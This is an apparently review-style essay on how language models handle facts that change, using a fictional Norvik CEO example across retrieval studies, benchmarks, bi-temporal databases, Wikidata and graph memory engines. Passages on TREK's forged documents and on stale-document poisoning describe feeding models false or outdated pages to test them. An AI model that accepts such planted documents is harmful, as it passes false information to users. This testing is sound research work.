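Across five sets of questions, Han and colleagues used ResMem to raise the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 32.83 to 34.48. With one setting of γ for all 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and broke 381 right ones, a net gain of less than 1% of the questions. An earlier memory of the same size corrected 633 and broke 482. ResMem also needs less storage to build. On a sample of Wikipedia, it kept 32 gigabytes of training material, compared with 602 for the earlier method.

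ResMem in its present form doesn't fix stale facts, because its memory was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021 and so has its own knowledge cutoff. If that copy named Ruiz, correcting the name would take more training, since the memory has no entry to replace. The design does offer a way to add a large body of settled knowledge without changing the original model.

### The case for weights

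The main argument for storing facts in the weights is that it avoids retrieval failures. A search can return nothing useful, or return passages that mislead the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, giving Llama-3.1-8B five Wikipedia passages per question lowered its average score from 33.2 to 30.3, though a stronger search or a more capable model might reverse that result.

Storing knowledge in the weights should also help when an answer draws on many facts. To explain why a supplier's collapse would hurt Norvik, a model has to combine what it has learned about contracts, credit, shipping and the industry. It can't look up each piece separately, and it may fail to identify which pieces it needs. This argument seems right for general knowledge, but the evidence for specific facts is mixed. WikiBigEdit shows that a simple search can do badly on two-step questions. Yet on HotpotQA, a test of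 such questions, retrieval raised Mistral's score from 21.0 to 29.8, while continued training lowered it to 16.0.

A model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. Singh and colleagues let models search their own training text, which gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of searching text that was new to them. Most of the gain therefore came from having the information in context when answering. On multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more for the larger and more thoroughly trained models than for the smaller ones.

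The advantage in speed is easier to measure. With a seven-billion-weight model, Lu and colleagues found that the first word of an answer took 32 milliseconds without retrieval, 45 with MoM and 135 with ordinary retrieval. Long retrieved passages also take up room in the context window and cost money to process each time, which adds up for a service that answers millions of short questions. The Norvik briefing takes several tool calls anyway, so saving a tenth of a second doesn't justify relying on the weights for a name that may have changed.

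## Searching current documents at answer time

A search corrects the briefing only if it finds a report of Ben Osei's appointment and the model then relies on that report rather than on older pages in the results or the name it learned in training.

### How software picks the passages

A document search starts with a query, such as "Norvik chief executive", which the model usually writes. Software scores every passage in the store against the query and places the best few, often five or ten, in the context window. The model then answers from those passages.

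The older way to score a passage is to count the query's words in it and give rare words more weight, so that "Norvik" counts for more than "chief". The newer way compares meanings. A small model called an encoder turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts are about similar things. For a query vector q and a passage vector d, the usual measure is

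similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Searching by cosine similarity can find "Osei takes the helm at Norvik", even though that sentence shares only the company's name with the query.

Neither score accounts for dates. "Ana Ruiz is the chief executive of Norvik" and "Ben Osei is the chief executive of Norvik" contain the same query words, so they get the same word-count score. Vectors do little better. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that the encoders are not trained to distinguish between times, so the closest passage may be accurate but about the wrong year.

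A program can't tell an update from a repetition by similarity alone. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) tested 98 pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average similarity to it of 0.812, while statements that reworded it averaged 0.800. Contradictions can score higher because swapping one name for another changes a sentence less than rephrasing it does. The sample is tiny and Yadav's company makes a memory system meant to solve this problem, but the explanation is sound.

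This problem is severe in law, where successive versions of a statute may differ by only a few words. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) concludes that without a date filter, a similarity search has no principled way to pick the version in force on a given day.

### Dates, filters and second searches

The simplest remedy is to lower a page's score as it ages. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a search engine that held both current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. When the engine ignored age, the top five results included an outdated page for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. When it lowered the scores of older pages, the share with an outdated page fell to 49.5%, but the share with a current page also fell, to 70.2%.

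Ranking old pages lower is also a mistake when the question is about the past. To find out who ran Norvik in 2025, software should look for passages about 2025, whenever they were written. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that reads the date in the question and keeps only passages within a window around it. If the question gives only a year, the window starts at one year either side. If it contains no passages, the system widens it to 1.75 years, then to about 2.9 and finally to 4. The system also reads dates inside the text, so the sentence "Ruiz was chief executive from 2021 to 2026" exactly matches a question about 2025.

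On 193 questions about six subjects the researchers had held back, this system answered exactly right 76.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a fixed window of two years either side. On 500 questions from an established test, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gains came from two other parts of the system, one that discarded passages about the wrong subject and one that picked the best sentence. A simple program copied the answers from the text, so the experiment tests the search, not how a language model would use the results.

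A third remedy is to search again. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (2026) reviews systems that do this by making search part of the tool-calling loop. A model that finds only last autumn's profile of Ruiz could detect that the profile is old and search for "Norvik new chief executive 2026". Agarwal and colleagues' system also repeated searches, which added delay but no correct answers. However, their software mostly widened the same search, whereas a language model can write a different query.

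### Search on fast-changing questions

The most informative test of the whole process is TREK (Temporal Reasoning over Evolving Knowledge), described in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its 144 questions about fast-changing facts come from three existing benchmarks, and most need several steps of reasoning. The models answered them first from their weights and then with web search.

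| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |

Search helped every model that Hu and colleagues tested, but the best one still got three questions in ten wrong. On the 64 hardest questions, which question writers had revised until leading models failed them, no model scored above 57%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the best scores today are probably higher.

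A score of 48.6% without search looks high for fast-changing facts. This is probably partly because 91 of the questions ask about the state of the world in 2025, and GPT-5.4's knowledge runs to August of that year.

The choice of search tool made a large difference. GPT-5.4 got its 70.1% with OpenAI's own search. With three other tools it scored between 36.1% and 43.1%, worse than with no search. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool. Hu and colleagues don't establish why GPT-5.4 did so badly with the other three. It may have learned to work with OpenAI's tool in training, or poor search results may have led it to abandon correct answers it would otherwise have given.

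### Separating bad searches from bad reasoning

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the search or the reasoning failed. Hu and colleagues distinguished the two failures by checking what each search returned and then rerunning the model on selected evidence.

They first checked whether the search results included the pages known to contain the answer, or other pages with the same facts. If the evidence was missing, a judging model decided whether the queries had been reasonable. In the second stage, the tested model answered the question again with only the correct evidence. If it succeeded, it tried once more with that evidence mixed into its original search results. They ran this stage even when the search had failed, so one wrong answer could have two causes.

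| Diagnosis | What the check or rerun showed | Example for Norvik |
|---|---|---|
| Poor query | Evidence missing, and no query aimed at it | The model searched for "Ana Ruiz Norvik" |
| Failed search | Evidence missing despite a sensible query | The search engine returned only old profiles |
| Misreading | Wrong even with the correct evidence alone | Given only the notice of the change, the model named the outgoing chief executive |
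| Distraction | Right with the correct evidence alone, wrong once the other results were added | The model named Osei until the old profile was back in view |

Reasoning after the search was the main bottleneck. Reasoning errors occurred in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures and 100% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while poor queries or failed searches contributed to 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. Most of the reasoning failures were distractions, in which the model had the answer but dropped it because of a conflicting page.

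These percentages rest on few cases, since together with the paper's significance tests they imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. But two people who checked 94 diagnoses across the models agreed with nearly all of them. The result also differs sharply from MCP-Atlas, where the answers don't change over time and mistakes made after the right tool calls accounted for only about 13% of failures. The two studies sorted failures differently, but the contrast is what one would expect if conflicting versions of a fact make the last step hard.

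Benchmarks of changing facts go out of date like other knowledge stores, and this explains some of the models' apparent failures. Hu and colleagues set aside cases in which the answer key was wrong, and in 76% of those the true answer had changed since the key was written.

### What happens when misleading pages are added

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a version of the test with fixed documents. Each question came with the correct evidence and up to 20 misleading documents. With only the correct evidence, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8%. It could not have scored 100%, because the researchers kept the faulty answer keys.

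Adding outdated pages, like last autumn's profile of Ruiz, lowered the score only to 64.6%. When the researchers replaced half of the outdated pages with pages that answered a slightly different question, the score fell to 55.6%. For Norvik, such a page might be a recent article about the head of its German subsidiary. These pages are harder to reject because they are often newer than the correct one, so picking the newest page gives the wrong answer.

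The last two settings added deliberately false documents, which were either old pages with new dates or copies of the correct page with the answer changed. The model scored 43.1% when it could see each document's source and 34.0% when the sources were hidden. Seeing the sources helped because the false documents had web addresses such as "totally-real-news.info".

Accuracy barely changed between 5 and 20 outdated pages, so the number of documents doesn't explain the decline. Source and date labels matter much more. When Hu and colleagues swapped the source names on true and false documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping dates between current and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3 points.

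Hu and colleagues present this reliance on labels as a weakness, but it is also fairly sensible. A reader who knew nothing else about Norvik could hardly tell a well-made forgery from the real announcement without checking who published it. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could always identify the correct answer, though the researchers accept that some of the others may be ambiguous. The 34.0% figure therefore describes an attack, and 55.6% is the better guide for ordinary web research.

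The small loss from outdated pages is the most relevant figure for stale facts, and it looks better than earlier results. In an earlier study, Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a current passage and two irrelevant ones, and it answered 93.0% of questions correctly. Adding one outdated passage lowered that to 80.8% and raised the share of wrong answers (as opposed to "I don't know") from 4.3% to 14.6%, even though the model had the current date, the date of every document and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The models they tested tended to give confident wrong answers when the search returned an outdated passage and no current one, but more often answered "I don't know" when it returned neither.

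The order of the passages also mattered, but in opposite ways for different models. Llama 3.1 70B did best with the newest passage first, at 88.0%, and worst with the oldest first, at 74.4%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 40.8% with the newest first and 61.7% with the oldest first. Tuning the order for one model could therefore harm another's results. All these models are now old, so the smaller loss in TREK, 6 points compared with 12 here, may reflect progress, though the questions and documents also differ.

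### Turning documents into records before answering

If models are bad at weighing twenty conflicting pages at once, it might help to organise the evidence first. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. Reranking multiplies each document's relevance by a weight for its age,

weight = 2^(−(age in days ÷ 365)²)

so that a document keeps half its score after one year and a sixteenth after two. Filtering has the model judge whether each document is relevant, meets every condition in the question and is trustworthy, and then answer from those it keeps.

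The third method, structured evidence, comes closest to the idea behind a knowledge graph. The model writes a short record for each document, with the key passage, the answer it supports, and whether it addresses the question or competes with other evidence. The record is also meant to include dates and sources where they are available. A second call then compares the candidate answers and picks one. For Norvik, it might choose between "Ruiz, magazine profile, autumn 2025" and "Osei, company notice, March 2026".

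These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

| Method | Outdated pages | Outdated and off-target pages | False pages added, sources shown | False pages added, sources hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Reranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Structured evidence | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

Structured evidence led by only 0.7 points in the hardest setting, or one question out of 144. When the sources were visible, it did worse than answering directly. The other two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, gained little or nothing from it in any setting.

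Hu and colleagues don't explain why the method fell short, but its design suggests two reasons. A record repeats any errors in the document it came from, and writing the record doesn't test whether the document is true. A forged announcement therefore produces a record as tidy as a real one does. Filtering asks the model to judge whether a document is true, which would explain why it helped most against false pages.

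The method may also have lost the dates and sources that models depend on. The instruction for the first step doesn't include either among the fields of each record, and the second step receives only the records. This fits the results for GPT-5.4-mini, which gained nine points from visible sources when answering directly but less than one with structured evidence. It fits the other two models poorly, since they kept most or all of that benefit. They may have copied dates and sources into the text of the records without being asked.

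The experiment is a poor guide to how a maintained graph would perform. The model made its records in a few moments from documents it had never seen, and the records were discarded afterwards. Those who maintain a graph can check each report against existing records as it arrives, and can reject reports from unknown sources. Systems that search a graph of dated events need their own tests. TREK does show that putting evidence into a structured form doesn't by itself resolve a conflict.

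### When memory and text disagree

The pages in the context window can also conflict with the model's own memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict, all of which could occur in the Norvik briefing. The report of Osei's appointment may contradict the name in the weights, the magazine profile may contradict the report, and the weights may hold both names.

A model is less likely to follow a supplied document when it contradicts something the model's training text repeated often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that a Llama model followed the supplied text 84.6% of the time when its own knowledge of a fact was weak, but 53.8% when it was strong. When two passages disagree, models also tend to follow the one that matches what they learned in training. A model trained while Ruiz was in charge will therefore tend to favor an old profile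 of her over the news about Osei.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, report a real case much like Norvik's. On 8 August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

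With search, the seven model setups in the study gave the current answer to between 86% and 95% of direct questions about facts that had changed since their training. Many of their errors came from reading only the few lines of each page shown in the search results. Across all the tasks, answers were stale 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

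That comparison could just mean that models skip the reading on certain kinds of question. In a second, more convincing experiment, Walters and colleagues gave models 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page in a list of search results, and none when the same page was already in its context window. For the small Qwen3 8B, the number only fell from 16 to 8, so some failures remain even when the model has the answer in its context.

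For those cases, the researchers estimated which club each model favoured at successive layers. In two of the three models, the new club led at first and the old one overtook it in the final layers. In the third, the old club led throughout. The prompts themselves stated the old club as a fact, so these results don't isolate the effect of the models' memory. In the search experiments, old snippets may also have contributed to the errors, since they showed the former club for 70% of the athletes.

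Telling models to trust the text more does not solve the problem, because the text may be wrong. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false news passages. GPT-5.1 accepted the false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its knowledge cutoff and 92.0% for events after it, when it had little memory that could contradict the passage. When told to check the passage's reliability but answer from it, the model accepted the false answer 74.8% of the time for events before the cutoff. The instruction also reduced accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A true report about Osei and a false one look the same to a model trained before March 2026, since both contradict what it remembers.

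### Documents that don't say when they expired

Searching can also make a model's answers worse if it returns outdated documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. Without a document, GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to 83 of the medical questions. When given one outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

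The researchers call that run a stress test, and the way they worded the request greatly affected the results. When they simply included the document, a small Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a small Qwen model 37%. When they told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many companies give their systems a similar instruction to stop them from making things up.

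Ranking newer documents higher lowered these error rates slightly, by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing and could favour the outdated document when the dates were wrong.

In a more precise experiment on 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, setting it once before the reversal and once after. Correct answers would follow the document the first time and contradict it the second. Changing the date alone made only a small difference to the answers. When the researchers added an explicit statement of when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

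A plain sentence was therefore nearly as good as a table, and neither needed a graph. The end date made the difference, and the old document can't supply it. A profile written last autumn could not mention that Ruiz would leave on 1 March, so somebody has to record the date later and attach it to the earlier claim.

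## How a graph records a fact that changes

A triple such as (Norvik, chief executive, Ana Ruiz) holds only a subject, a relation and an object, so it has no place to record an end date when the claim becomes outdated.

### From a triple to a bi-temporal record

A graph can store a validity interval with each fact, giving the start and end dates between which the fact held in the world. If Ruiz took the job on 1 March 2021, her interval runs from that day to 1 March 2026, and Osei's runs from 1 March 2026 with no end date. Designers usually include the start date and exclude the end date, so only Osei holds the job on 1 March 2026. A missing end date means only that nobody has reported an end, so it isn't evidence that Osei still has the job.

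*Time and Space* (2026), a review of memory systems for agents, describes an earlier design that stamps each observation with a time. The timestamp shows when the agent noted that Ruiz was chief executive, but not how long she held the post.

The record also needs a recording interval, the period during which the store listed it as correct. Osei's job began on 1 March, but the store received the report on 4 March, so the recording interval starts three days after the validity interval. Database researchers call the validity interval valid time and the recording interval transaction time, and they call a record with both bi-temporal. The idea is older than language models and didn't come from knowledge graphs. *The TSQL2 Data Model*, a 1990s proposal by Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo, counted more than two dozen earlier schemes for adding time to ordinary databases.

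With provenance added, the full record is

(subject, relation, object, [valid from, valid to), [recorded from, recorded to), source)

This no longer fits in a triple. Polleres, Pernisch and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Knowledge Evolve in Open Knowledge Graphs?*, describe two ways round the problem. One is to make the appointment an entity of its own and attach the details to it:

```
(Norvik, has appointment, appointment 2)
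(appointment 2, role, chief executive)
(appointment 2, holder, Ben Osei)
(appointment 2, start, 1 March 2026)
(appointment 2, source, report of 4 March)
```

The other way is to use a property graph, in which the link between Norvik and Osei can itself carry dates and a source. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2024) also describes RDF-star, a more compact notation that lets one triple describe another, though not all software supports it.

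### Who led Norvik on 2 March?

Before 4 March the store had one record of Norvik's chief executive, row A below. When the report arrived, the software ended row A's recording interval and added rows B and C.

| Row | Chief executive | Validity interval | Recording interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana Ruiz | 1 March 2021, no end | 3 March 2021 to 4 March 2026 | Company notice of 2021 |
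| B | Ana Ruiz | 1 March 2021 to 1 March 2026 | 4 March 2026, no end | Notice of 2021 and report of 4 March |
| C | Ben Osei | 1 March 2026, no end | 4 March 2026, no end | Report of 4 March |

A query now takes two dates, the day in question and the day on which the store's contents should count:

```
who_led(company, day, as_recorded_on):
    find the row for this company where
        day is within the validity interval, and
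        as_recorded_on is within the recording interval
    return the name in that row

who_led(Norvik, 2 March, as_recorded_on = today)      returns Ben Osei
who_led(Norvik, 2 March, as_recorded_on = 2 March)    returns Ana Ruiz
```

Osei led Norvik on 2 March, and row C gives his name. But on that day the store contained only row A, so it would have returned Ruiz.

Ruiz needs two rows because simpler updates lose the result the store would have returned on 2 March. Replacing Ruiz's name with Osei's would leave a single row and no trace of that result. If an engineer instead kept row A and added an end date of 1 March, the store could still return who ran Norvik in January. But a query for what it would have returned on 2 March would find nobody, because Ruiz's only row would end on 1 March and Osei's would not begin until the 4th.

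Old answers matter when somebody has acted on them. Martin Fowler's *Temporal Patterns* gives the example of a company that ran its payroll on 25 February using a pay rate that it later had to correct. If the tax authorities ask about the cheque, the company has to know both the rate it used and the correct rate. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a bi-temporal graph for language models, says that the recording dates let it reconstruct "a past answer rather than a past world". For Norvik, those dates show whether a briefing that wrongly names Ruiz came before or after the store received the news.

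*TGMS* (2026), another bi-temporal design, points out that a store must also distinguish a change in the world from a mistake in its own records. Ruiz really was chief executive, so her record gets an end date. If the store had listed Norvik's finance director as chief executive by mistake, no validity interval would be right. The software should stop returning that record instead of presenting the finance director as a former chief executive.

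### How Wikidata stores the same change

Wikidata, the public graph behind several of the tests described earlier, attaches dates to a triple with what it calls qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write a statement as

(s, p, v)[q₁: v₁, …, qₙ: vₙ]

where s, p and v are the subject, relation and object, and each q is a qualifier with its own value. In Wikidata, Norvik's two chief executives would look roughly like this:

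```
(Norvik, chief executive, Ana Ruiz)[start: 1 March 2021, end: 1 March 2026]   rank: normal
(Norvik, chief executive, Ben Osei)[start: 1 March 2026]                      rank: preferred
```

Each statement can also have references, which show where the claim comes from but not whether it is correct. Editors use the statement's rank for that, following Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*. The current mayor of a city gets the preferred rank, while former mayors keep the normal rank and receive an end date. Editors give the deprecated rank to claims that were never correct, such as the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. *TGMS* makes the same distinction between a change in the world and an error in the record.

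Ranks also control what a simple query returns. It returns the preferred statements if there are any, and otherwise the normal ones. If an editor adds Osei and enters every date correctly but leaves Ruiz with the preferred rank, a program that queries for the chief executive but not the dates will still get Ruiz. If both statements have the normal rank, it will get both names, with nothing to show which is current.

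Wikidata's graph has no recording interval. Polleres and colleagues note that the times of edits are in the edit histories, outside the graph. The graph contains dates such as 1937, when Picasso painted *Guernica*, but not dates such as 28 November 2012, when the painting's Wikidata entry was created. A query could therefore find who led Norvik on 2 March, but somebody would have to look through old edits to learn whom Wikidata named as leader on that day.

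Even when a graph has a place for dates, editors may leave it empty. In January 2025, about 20% of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements had qualifiers. By Falquet and Aljalbout's counts, more than half of those were statements about authors, with a qualifier giving the author's place in a list. Many facts, such as a person's birthplace, need no dates, but the shortage of recorded disputes is harder to excuse. In *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues found that only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata had a record of a dispute over who made them, compared with 8.5% in a Dutch art collection.

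### What explicit records make easier

One advantage of an explicit record is that a fact has to be changed in only one place. In *Neo4j makes knowledge graphs shared context for AI agents*, Gayton (2026) reports the views of Jesús Barrasa, an executive at the graph database company Neo4j. Barrasa argues that companies tend to write what each agent should know into that agent's own instructions, and get inconsistent results. If ten agents' instructions each name Norvik's chief executive, somebody has to correct all ten when that person is replaced. Neo4j sells graphs, but Barrasa's argument would apply equally to a shared table.

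Software can also check explicit records against rules. *TOKI* (2026), a design for agents' memories, defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and relation, different objects and overlapping validity intervals. The intervals overlap if

start₁ < end₂ and start₂ < end₁

Rows B and C pass this test because Osei's start date is not before Ruiz's end date; both are 1 March. But Osei's appointment conflicts with row A, which has no end date. With this check, the software would therefore have detected on 4 March that Ruiz's record needed an end date.

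*TOKI*'s definition is too broad for many relations. Norvik's board has several members at once, so records naming two different members don't contradict each other. The paper's own example is a patient, Alice, with one record for penicillin and another for amoxicillin, but a patient can take two medicines at once. Someone has to decide for each relation whether it allows one value or several. Even "chief executive" can have more than one value, since some companies have two.

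Explicit records, unlike a model's weights, can also be searched for everything that a change affects. If the report of 4 March turns out to be false, a query can list every record that came from it. Another query can find every company where Ruiz is still recorded as a current officer.

In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the delete command closes both of a fact's time intervals but physically removes nothing. This is useful for audits, but it does not satisfy a person's legal right to have data erased. To honour an erasure request, an engineer must remove the rows, and the store can then no longer reconstruct the answers that depended on them.

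### When a change reaches linked facts

Knowledge editing often corrected a fact but left the facts that follow from it unchanged. A graph avoids this problem if software works out the linked fact when somebody asks for it. Take the question of who runs the company that owns the Harbour Street plant:

```
owner  = current owner of (Harbour Street plant)     gives Norvik
leader = current chief executive of (owner)          gives Ben Osei
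```

The answer changes as soon as row C is in the store. No record connects the plant directly to Osei, so there is no such record to go out of date. Answering "Which company does Ben Osei run?" takes no further update either, because a query can follow the same record in reverse.

Updating the graph doesn't update conclusions already saved as text. In February, a model might have written the note "Ana Ruiz must approve any closure of the Harbour Street plant". After the update of 4 March, a document search can still return that note, and its wording doesn't show that it depended on who was chief executive. If the software saved each conclusion with a list of the records behind it, it could mark the note for review when row A closed.

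### The argument for explicit knowledge

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) makes a broader case for explicit records. Doug Lenat had spent four decades building Cyc, which holds tens of millions of hand-written statements and rules and includes software that draws conclusions from them. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, several of which concern updating. The AI should have the source and history of each fact, revise earlier conclusions when new information arrives and, in critical uses, tell people when it retracts an answer. When its picture of a person or of the world changes, it should add "temporally tagged revisions rather than overwriting" the old one.

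Cyc handles time by placing statements in contexts. One context might cover 2023, so the statements in it needn't repeat the date. When an editor enters something that contradicts an existing statement, a tool flags the conflict, and the editor can assign each statement to the years in which it held. Rules apply across contexts. For example, a country generally doesn't have two kings at the same time, which is the Norvik rule applied to kings.

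This is an argument for explicit knowledge, but Lenat and Marcus don't think graphs go far enough. They class knowledge graphs among the fast but limited forms of logic, which they compare to "baby-talk". Cyc began with a format much like a knowledge graph, and its builders moved to a richer language because they needed to express general rules and statements about what people believe or intend. They have a point about rules, because "A company has one chief executive at a time" applies to every company, and an ordinary triple about Norvik can't express it.

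The richer language had drawbacks. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to build, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception elsewhere as lukewarm, possibly because it is a closed system. Cyc was also slow, so it works out some conclusions in advance, such as which places lie inside which others. These stored conclusions have the same weakness as the note about Harbour Street, because software must recompute them when a fact they depend on changes.

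Lenat and Marcus report no test on facts that have changed. They say that nearly all of Cyc's hand-written entries are general rules, and that Cyc looks up most individual facts on the internet or in outside databases. Cyc would therefore need an outside source to find Norvik's chief executive, and its history shows little about how much work it takes to keep such facts current.

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, argue for graphs in particular. In their view, language models handle language well and generalise to new tasks, but their factual knowledge is unreliable and hard to inspect. Graphs store explicit facts that people can check and add to, but they are incomplete and can't interpret ordinary language. Pan and colleagues propose using graphs to support models, models to help build graphs, and systems in which each improves the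 other.

Their plan for supporting models includes both training a model on the graph and letting it consult the graph when answering. Training would put Ruiz's name back in the weights, where it would go out of date like any other fact. Only a lookup at answer time would benefit from row C.

Pan and colleagues list the ability to evolve as a strength of graphs, but also say that graphs are hard to build and that existing methods handle change poorly. These claims can both be true because adding one triple about Osei is easy, but someone or something has to notice that he was appointed, and notice changes to every other fact in the graph. Pan and colleagues hope that language models will take over much of this work.

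### What a dated table can do

The records in the Norvik example form a table, which an ordinary database can store as it is. *post-graph-rag* runs inside the PostgreSQL database. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that keeps its main graph in memory and its dated history in PostgreSQL, a choice influenced by earlier work showing that bi-temporal graphs need specialised storage.

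PostgreSQL's rule against overlapping dates also works with two periods. The line below adapts it for Norvik from a table of racing drivers' contracts in *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026):

```sql
exclude using gist (company with =, valid_period with &&, recorded_period with &&)
```

Here `=` means "the same" and `&&` means "overlaps". The database rejects a new row only if an existing row is about the same company and overlaps the new row in both its validity and recording periods. Rows A and B overlap only in validity, and rows B and C overlap only in recording, so all three can stay.

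PostgreSQL's developers planned a command for version 19 that would split a dated row when only part of its period changed. They withdrew it on 15 September 2026 because a change could be lost if two people edited the same row at once. In one demonstration, a user changed a driver's team for 2007 to 2010 while another changed it for 2011. The database reported to the second user that it had updated zero rows, but it gave no error and did not save the 2011 change. Locking the row beforehand prevents the loss, and any graph that splits dated records needs similar protection.

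Graphs make it easier to follow chains of relations, like the one from Norvik's suppliers to a director who once worked with Osei, because a graph query can describe the whole path in one pattern. A table query can follow the same chain, but its author has to specify how the tables join at each step. This becomes awkward if the number of steps is unknown, as when Norvik owns a company through a series of subsidiaries.

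A search that follows a chain of facts has to check that their dates overlap, whether the facts are stored in a graph or a table. If Osei worked at a firm from 2012 to 2016 and the director was there from 2017 to 2020, a search that ignores dates will connect two people who were never colleagues.

The advantage is mostly convenience. In March 2026 PostgreSQL's developers added graph queries that the program would translate into ordinary table queries (*Waiting for PostgreSQL 19*). They removed the feature on 7 September (Command Prompt, *Two features just left PostgreSQL 19*), but the design shows that one set of records can serve both kinds of query.

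A graph can also store new kinds of relation without a redesign. Suppose the report of 4 March adds that Ruiz will stay on as an adviser to the board. Software can add this to the graph as a record with the new relation "adviser". A table built for chief executives has no place for advisers, so an engineer must create another table and perhaps change the programs that use the data.

A more general table, with columns for subject, relation, object, dates and source, could hold the adviser at once. *Quipu* (2026) describes a knowledge graph built on a log of much this form. The graph and the table are then the same records, and the choice is between a general layout and one designed for particular facts. The general layout is easier to misuse. If one program writes "chief executive" and another writes "CEO", the rule against two office-holders will miss the conflict between Ruiz and Osei.

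Kellogg (2026), a software architect, is a useful source because he says in *Knowledge Graphs* that he hates them. He thinks an ordinary SQL database is enough for almost anyone, and that designing a good set of relations takes a lot of expert work and still leaves out things that matter. Yet he now tracks AI news with a graph, which stores what sources reported and leaves the question of what is true until somebody asks. When he told an agent to report anything that conflicted with the graph, it sent him surprising and useful updates for 12 hours, which he had found very hard to achieve with plain text. He doesn't report trying the same thing with a dated table, so his experience is better evidence for structured records than for graphs in particular.

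## How models write to a graph and query it

In memory systems for agents, a language model usually has to turn news written as ordinary text into dated records. When it reads "Ben Osei took over from Ana Ruiz on 1 March", it has to work out that the graph needs an end date for Ruiz and a new record for Osei, so the graph can be no more accurate than the model's reading of the text.

### One message through Graphiti

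Graphiti is the open-source engine behind Zep, a commercial memory service for agents. The paper *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Graphiti handles each incoming message. Suppose a colleague of the user writes on 4 March, "Ben Osei took over from Ana Ruiz as Norvik's chief executive on 1 March."

1. The software stores the message word for word as an "episode", together with its sending time.
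2. A model reads it along with the four messages before it and lists the entities, which here are the colleague, Osei, Ruiz and Norvik.
3. The software searches the graph for entities with similar names or descriptions, and a model decides whether any of them is the same person or company.
4. A model extracts facts, each joining two entities, such as "Ben Osei is chief executive of Norvik".
5. A model works out when each fact began and ended, using the sending time to interpret phrases like "two weeks ago".
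6. A model compares each new fact with related facts in the graph. If two facts contradict each other and their dates overlap, the software closes the old one.

Rasmussen and colleagues used fixed database queries to write the results to the graph, rather than queries written by the model, because they wanted a consistent format and fewer hallucinations.

Each fact has four timestamps. If the graph already contained Ruiz's appointment, they would now read:

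| Timestamp | What it records | Ruiz's fact | Osei's fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| `valid_at` | When the fact became true | 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2026 |
| `invalid_at` | When it stopped being true | 1 March 2026 | Empty |
| `created_at` | When the store added it | 3 March 2021 | 4 March 2026 |
| `expired_at` | When the store marked it as ended | 4 March 2026 | Empty |

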